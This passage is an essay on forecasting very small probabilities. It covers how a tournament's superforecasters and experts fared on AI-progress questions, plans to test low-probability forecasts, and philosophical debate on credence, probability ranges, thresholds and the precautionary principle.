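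The superforecasters clearly underestimated AI progress, but it is hard to know by how much, because the four outcomes were far from independent. Faster progress in AI made all four more likely. If they had been independent, their probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and seeing all four happen would count heavily against the forecasts. At the other extreme, if the Olympiad result guaranteed the other three, less surprising results, the chance of all four would be 2.3 percent, the same as for the Olympiad result alone.

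The same uncertainty affects the comparison with the experts. Multiplying the experts' four probabilities gives about 1 in 500, which would favour their view of AI progress by roughly 65 to 1. If the four outcomes were a single surprise, the advantage would be closer to 4 to 1. An earlier contest doesn't add much independent evidence. *AI forecasting* describes its forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, which were also far too low, but they covered two of the same benchmarks during the same period of rapid progress.

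Both groups made the opposite error about green technology, expecting it to advance faster than it did. The superforecasters' median estimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the AI results don't show that forecasters generally give too little probability to change.

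Across all settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. If 30 independent events each have a 1 percent probability, there is a 74 percent chance that none happens, in which case nobody scores better than someone who predicted that none would.

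The tournament's lowest probability for any of these AI outcomes was 2.3 percent, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of 1 percent and almost none about forecasts of 0.1 percent. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is barely any evidence.

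### A plan for testing tiny probabilities

In 2023, the institute announced that it wanted to find out whether top forecasters can compare very small probabilities. According to Morris, this matters for policy because some defenders of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, governments should treat the smaller figure as though it were the larger one. Governments would then take the same precautions against both risks, even though one is a thousand times smaller.

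The institute planned to check whether forecasters' judgments contradict one another. An example in Hickman's reply unintentionally contains such a contradiction. She imagines somebody who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, and the chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps to shut down the US power grid at 1 percent. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. But a 1 percent chance of the attack, times one in a thousand, is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk the person started with. Hickman calls the increase tenfold, which would have been consistent, but it is a thousandfold. If someone who works with forecasts can be off by a factor of a hundred in a made-up example, others can easily make the same mistake with their real beliefs.

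A consistency check doesn't need outcomes, so it works even for forecasts of extinction. But people can be consistent and wrong. Someone who multiplied all her small probabilities by ten would still pass many such checks, because the ratios between them would stay the same.

The second part of the plan was to test forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers can find out the true probability. For instance, they could run a computer model of an epidemic a million times and count how often the disease kills more than half of the population. If this happened in 1,000 runs, its probability would be very close to 0.1 percent. Forecasters would study the model's rules and a few sample runs, then estimate the probability. Because researchers could compare each estimate with a true probability rather than a single outcome, they might learn more from 50 such questions than from thousands of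 real events. Skill at judging a model with fixed rules might not carry over to the real world, but if forecasters couldn't tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent even in a simulation, we would have little reason to trust them on AI.

The institute also wanted to try comparisons with known risks such as lightning. In a comment on the plan, Stan Pinsent suggested first asking for the power of ten, for example whether a risk is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a figure within that range. He also thought people who believe a risk is 0.000001 percent are much more likely to say 0.001 percent than the other way round. If he is right, surveys will usually overstate the smallest risks, and it would be a mistake to treat every tiny estimate as though it might be a thousand times too low. Tests in simulated worlds could show which error is more common.

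The institute has since published work on another part of the plan, in which people who disagreed about AI looked for nearer-term events that would change their minds. It also showed the graduates examples of known risks, but that survey measured how much their answers changed, not whether they could tell small probabilities apart. In 2025 it still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its upcoming work. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have published results from the consistency checks or the simulated worlds.

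## If the feeling is coarse, is the belief coarse too?

Someone may feel equally sure of escaping a 1 percent risk and a 0.1 percent risk. It can seem to follow that she doesn't really believe one is likelier than the other:

1. A credence is the strength of a person's felt confidence.
2. Her felt confidence does not differ between a 1 percent risk and a 0.1 percent risk.
3. So her credences in the two risks do not differ.

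If this argument is sound, people who go by feeling and answer "1 percent" rather than "0.1 percent" are reporting a difference that their beliefs don't contain. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

### The risk that nobody fears

The French naturalist Buffon came close to this line of thought in a 1777 essay, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translate into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. He wanted to know how small a probability has to be before a sensible person can treat it as zero. He reasoned that people fear death more than anything else, yet a healthy man of 56 does not fear dying in the next 24 hours. Buffon's mortality tables put the odds that a man of that age would survive the day at 10,189 to 1. He concluded that any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as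 zero, whether the outcome is feared or hoped for. By this rule, a man with one ticket in a lottery with a single prize and 10,000 blanks should treat his chance of winning as zero. Buffon thought that even if the man bought a ticket every day, one could bet him at even odds that he would die before he won.

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli wrote to Buffon in 1762 to approve of the method but question the number. He argued that the tables include people who are already ill and afraid, so a healthy man's chance of dying today must be smaller. Bernoulli suggested 1 in 100,000. Buffon granted that the healthy man's chance might be a little below 1 in 10,000, but saw little need to go as far as Bernoulli. Both men started from the same absence of fear, which gave no reason to prefer either threshold, because a man who is calm at 1 in 10,000 is also calm at 1 in 100,000.

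Buffon added that the choice made no difference to his main conclusions. One was about the St Petersburg gamble, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 écu for heads on the first toss and doubles with each further toss. Every possible length of game adds half an écu to the expected value, so the total has no limit. With Buffon's threshold, only games of up to 13 tosses count, and the gamble is worth 6.5 écus. With Bernoulli's, games of up to 16 tosses count, and it is worth 8. The choice would matter much more for a catastrophe. A 1 in 50,000 risk of killing eight billion people means 160,000 expected deaths, which Bernoulli's threshold would include and Buffon's would leave out.

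*On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old treatise on insurance mathematics, calls any such threshold arbitrary and notes that the philosopher Condorcet got a very different figure by a different method. But it grants that people might find it useful to know how large a risk their temperament lets them disregard.

Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, agreed that people ignore the chance of dying today, but he attributed their calm to thoughtlessness. He imagined a public lottery to choose someone for immediate death, with our name on one of the 10,000 tickets, and doubted that we would feel "perfectly easy". The ticket carries about the same risk as an ordinary day did for Buffon's 56-year-old, but it feels different.

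Gibbon's example shows that a lack of fear is poor evidence of a negligible risk, though it doesn't show that felt confidence, which is not the same as fear, would change in the same way. Buffon partly conceded the point about fear. He answered the objection that hope and fear may not track probability precisely by saying that he was measuring the reasons for those feelings, and that a wise man should judge his feelings by the probability. But if the probability should correct the feeling, the absence of a feeling can't show that the probability is effectively zero.

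### Differences that nobody can feel

Two risks "feeling the same" could mean that the feelings are exactly equal, or only that the person can't reliably tell them apart. Suppose we count a difference as felt if she ranks the two risks correctly at least 95 percent of the time. With a noise of two units of log odds, she ranks 10 and 1 percent correctly only about 80 percent of the time, and likewise 1 and 0.1 percent, but she reaches 95 percent when comparing 10 with 0.1 percent. So 10 percent feels like 1 percent, and 1 percent feels like 0.1 percent, but 10 percent doesn't feel like 0.1 percent.

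If her credence for 10 percent equalled her credence for 1 percent, and that equalled her credence for 0.1 percent, all three would be the same. The argument therefore needs the feelings to be exactly equal, not just hard to tell apart. They might be, if felt confidence has a hard floor or comes in only a few levels, as some experiments on perception suggest. If felt confidence is only noisy, the second premise is false, although she may not be able to tell which feeling is stronger.

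Even if two beliefs come with exactly equal feelings of confidence, the premise that they are therefore equally strong still needs defending. Suppose a woman has one ticket in a raffle of 1,000 tickets and one in a raffle of 10,000, with the same prize. She is sure she will lose both, and feels no surer about one than the other. Yet if she had to give up a ticket, she would give up the one for the larger raffle, because she knows the other is ten times as likely to win. If her credences explain her choice, they must differ.

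Somebody who identifies credence with feeling can reply that she merely knows how many tickets each raffle has, and that her own confidence is the same for both. This is consistent, but it gives up much of the reason for talking about credences, which people usually use to explain why someone insures her house or takes an umbrella. Here, her knowledge of the tickets would explain her choices without any help from her credence.

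People can also reach small probabilities by multiplying larger ones, which doesn't require a feeling for the small number. If a disaster requires three things to go wrong, and each has a 10 percent chance given that the ones before it have happened, its probability is 0.1 percent. But errors in the estimates carry over to the product. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of two, in a random direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3. Someone who doubles all three gets 0.8 percent, which is closer to 1 percent than to the true figure.

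A calculation can also be unsound, like the argument for a one-in-a-million risk discussed earlier. When the chance of a flaw in the calculation is much larger than the probability it produces, that probability is not a trustworthy estimate of the risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) make this point about the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva.

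Better arithmetic does little to help. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a million. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would leave the overall risk almost unchanged. A second calculation, equally reliable but with independent flaws, would reduce it to about 1 in 500 million. The estimate of the chance of disaster if a calculation is flawed may have to come from a feeling.

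### What could a credence be, if not a feeling?

The air in a room can be a tenth of a degree warmer than it was yesterday without anyone feeling it. A credence might likewise be a real state that feelings indicate only roughly.

On one view, a degree of belief, or credence, is a disposition to act. A woman has a credence of 1 percent in an event if she would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and a credence of 0.1 percent if she would pay only up to 10 cents. She has this disposition even when she is asleep and feels nothing. But people buy or refuse bets for many reasons besides how likely they think they are to win, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Some philosophers therefore treat credence as basic and don't define it in terms of anything else. On their view, we would learn about someone's credence from everything it helps to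 explain, such as her choices, her surprise and how she responds to evidence.

Both views allow credences to differ when feelings don't, but they don't guarantee that every small credence is precise. The woman with the raffle tickets knows how many there are, but someone judging an unprecedented catastrophe may have made no calculation and know of no useful comparison. If that person's actions, and their surprise if the disaster happened, would also fit credences of 1 percent and 0.1 percent equally well, it is hard to see what would make either figure the correct one. The argument from coarse feeling is therefore weak as a claim about all beliefs, but much stronger for someone who has only the feeling to go on.

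In *Intention as a Model for Belief*, Holton (2014) doubts that people have credences at all, at least as philosophers usually understand them. He compares belief to intention, which spares people from having to keep every option open. A family that decides each morning who will collect the children has fewer options than one that arranges it by phone during the day, but much less to keep track of. He thinks that, for similar reasons, creatures with limited memory form all-or-nothing beliefs and rely on them. When people do think about numerical probabilities, as in "I believe there is a one in six chance", the number is part of what they believe, not a measure of how strongly they believe it.

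Holton supports this with a well-known puzzle about medical tests. In one version, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, and a test comes out positive for 90 percent of women who have it and 9 percent of women who don't. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 9.2 percent.

Fewer than one in ten experienced doctors could work out the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer when they were given percentages. About half could when the same information came as counts: of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of these test positive, as do 89 of the other 990. Holton argues that if people reasoned with degrees of confidence, the percentages should be easier, because they supply the quantities that Bayes' theorem needs. He thinks people do better with counts because they are doing explicit arithmetic. But people might have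 degrees of confidence and still combine them badly. *Games, Beliefs and Credences* concludes that Holton's attack on credence fails but reveals important constraints on any theory of belief.

Holton's positive account suits small risks quite well. A person in doubt treats a claim and its denial as "live possibilities", which she takes into account when she reasons and plans. This attitude has no numerical grades. She may admit that a meteor could destroy her city tomorrow and still make no plans for it. She could ignore both a 1 percent risk and a 0.1 percent risk, or plan for both, while believing that one is ten times as likely as the other. Holton would agree that her credences don't differ, since he thinks she has none, but she could still know which raffle ticket to keep. For an AI catastrophe, she would need a reason to believe "the chance is 1 percent" rather than "the chance is 0.1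 percent", and a feeling that fits both isn't such a reason.

In *Uncertainty Without All the Doubt*, Norby (2015) asks whether degrees of belief can still explain and predict what people do, given evidence from psychology and behavioural economics that they vary widely. The college graduates are a striking case, since their median probability for AI extinction fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million when the question changed. Either their credences changed enormously with the question, or at least one set of answers reported those credences poorly.

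### A range instead of a number

The economist Reinhard Selten, quoted by Hey and colleagues, thought there is usually no good theoretical reason to put a very small probability at 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10 billion. If so, a person who gives a single figure claims more than she knows. Some philosophers hold that a range, such as 0.1 to 10 percent, better represents her state of belief. This is different from believing that every figure in the range is equally likely, which would give her a definite average of about 5 percent.

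Ranges can hide comparisons that the person can make. Suppose she puts the risk of some disaster at 0.1 to 10 percent, and knows that a worse version of it is exactly a tenth as likely. Her range for the worse version is then 0.01 to 1 percent. She is sure that the worse version is less likely, because its probability is a tenth of the first, whatever the first is. But someone who saw only the ranges might think she was unsure, because they overlap between 0.1 and 1 percent.

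Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, cite an estimate by Barrett and colleagues of the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The 90 percent range runs from 0.001 to 7 percent, so the upper end is 7,000 times the lower. Policymakers and the media often reduce such a range to one number. The simple average of the two ends is 3.5 percent, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 0.08 percent, about 42 times smaller.

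Rowe and Beard worry that people will see so wide a range and conclude that too little is known to act on. They think the high upper end is a reason to give the risk more attention than risks known to be much lower. That is reasonable when evidence supports the upper end, as it may when researchers have modelled how a false alarm could lead to war. But a person who knows nothing about a risk could give it a range of 0 to 100 percent, so prioritizing risks by their upper ends alone would put the ones people had never studied first.

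How precise a probability needs to be also depends on its use. Rowe and Beard point out that an insurer may need an accurate figure, but a government choosing which of two dangers to tackle first may only need to know which is more likely. Groups that disagree about the figure can sometimes work together if they accept the same upper or lower limit.

### Acting on a range

Let L be the loss from a catastrophe. If its probability is between 0.1 and 10 percent, the expected loss is between 0.001L and 0.1L. The table shows the value of a precaution that costs 0.01L and removes the risk completely.

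| Probability | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1L | 0.09L |
| 1% | 0.01L | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.001L | −0.009L |

The precaution is well worth taking at the upper end of the range, breaks even at 1 percent, and is not worth its cost at the lower end. Some decisions are the same wherever in the range the probability lies. Someone who goes by expected loss should take any precaution that costs less than 0.001L and refuse any that costs more than 0.1L.

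Between those limits, the worse mistake is to refuse the precaution when the risk is 10 percent, which loses ten times as much as taking it when the risk is 0.1 percent. If she thinks the true figure is one of these two, she should take the precaution as long as the chance that it is 10 percent exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. She can decide this without feeling the difference between 1 and 0.1 percent. She only has to judge whether 10 percent has at least a 9 percent chance of being the true figure, and people are better at judging probabilities of that size.

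Morris reported a more cautious proposal, which is to treat a tiny forecast as a larger one when forecasters can't tell the two apart. Stan Pinsent expects most errors to overstate tiny risks. He added that a few answers that are far too low do little harm if researchers use the median.

However, even rare underestimates matter when a government has only one forecast to go on. Suppose a forecaster assesses 1,000 risks of 0.000001 percent and labels 300 of them 0.001 percent. She also assesses 1,000 risks of 0.001 percent and labels 10 of them 0.000001 percent. She labels the rest correctly. She overstates risks 30 times as often as she understates them, which is the direction Pinsent expects. But the 710 risks she labels 0.000001 percent have an average probability of about 0.000015 percent, because 10 of them are 1,000 times larger than their label. A government should then multiply her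 smallest forecasts by about 15, not 1,000. In practice, the right factor depends on error rates that nobody has measured.

Always acting on the upper end also has no natural stopping point. If forecasters can't tell 0.001 percent from 0.01 percent, or 0.01 percent from 0.1 percent, and so on, a government that moved up at every step would end up treating a negligible risk as a serious one.

Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) finds a related difficulty in rules that ignore small differences in risk. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for caution about serious harms even when the science is uncertain. Most of its defenders don't want to forbid every action that makes a catastrophe slightly more likely. Stefánsson gives the example of AI research, which most people support for its benefits even if it adds to the risk of catastrophe. One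 way to allow such actions is to insist on the safer option only when the difference in risk is large enough.

Such a rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose a difference of half a percentage point in risk is large enough to decide the choice. Policy A has a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, B has 0.4 percent and C has 0.7 percent, and each brings much greater benefits than the one before. A planner can prefer B to A and C to B, because each step adds only 0.3 points of risk and the benefits make up for it. But C is 0.6 points riskier than A, so the rule requires her to prefer A to C. Somebody who responds only to differences she can feel could form the same kind of circular preferences, since 10 percent may feel like 1 percent and 1 percent like 0.1 percent.

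Daniel Steel, a defender of the principle, objected to an earlier proof of this kind because it assumed that benefits could exactly balance an increase in risk. A person who can sort the evidence for a catastrophe only into grades such as "some" and "minimal" cannot find that exact balance. Stefánsson replies that his proof requires only that some benefit at least makes up for some increase in risk, which people with coarse beliefs can also recognise. Defenders of the principle could still avoid his conclusion by holding that no benefit ever makes up for an increase in risk, but he thinks this is too implausible to take seriously.

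The other way to allow some risk is to set a threshold, as Buffon did, and accept any risk below it. A threshold avoids the circle but causes trouble when risks add up. Suppose a regulator accepts anything below 1 in 10,000 and considers 20 farm chemicals, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe. She approves each one, but together they carry a risk of about 1 in 5,000, which is above her threshold. Stefánsson shows that this can happen even if the chemicals don't interact. To avoid it, she would have to judge together all the chemicals that anyone might ever submit.

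Buffon's 56-year-old has the same problem with time. Each day he can treat his 1 in 10,190 chance of dying that day as zero, but at that rate his chance of dying within a year is about 3.5 percent.
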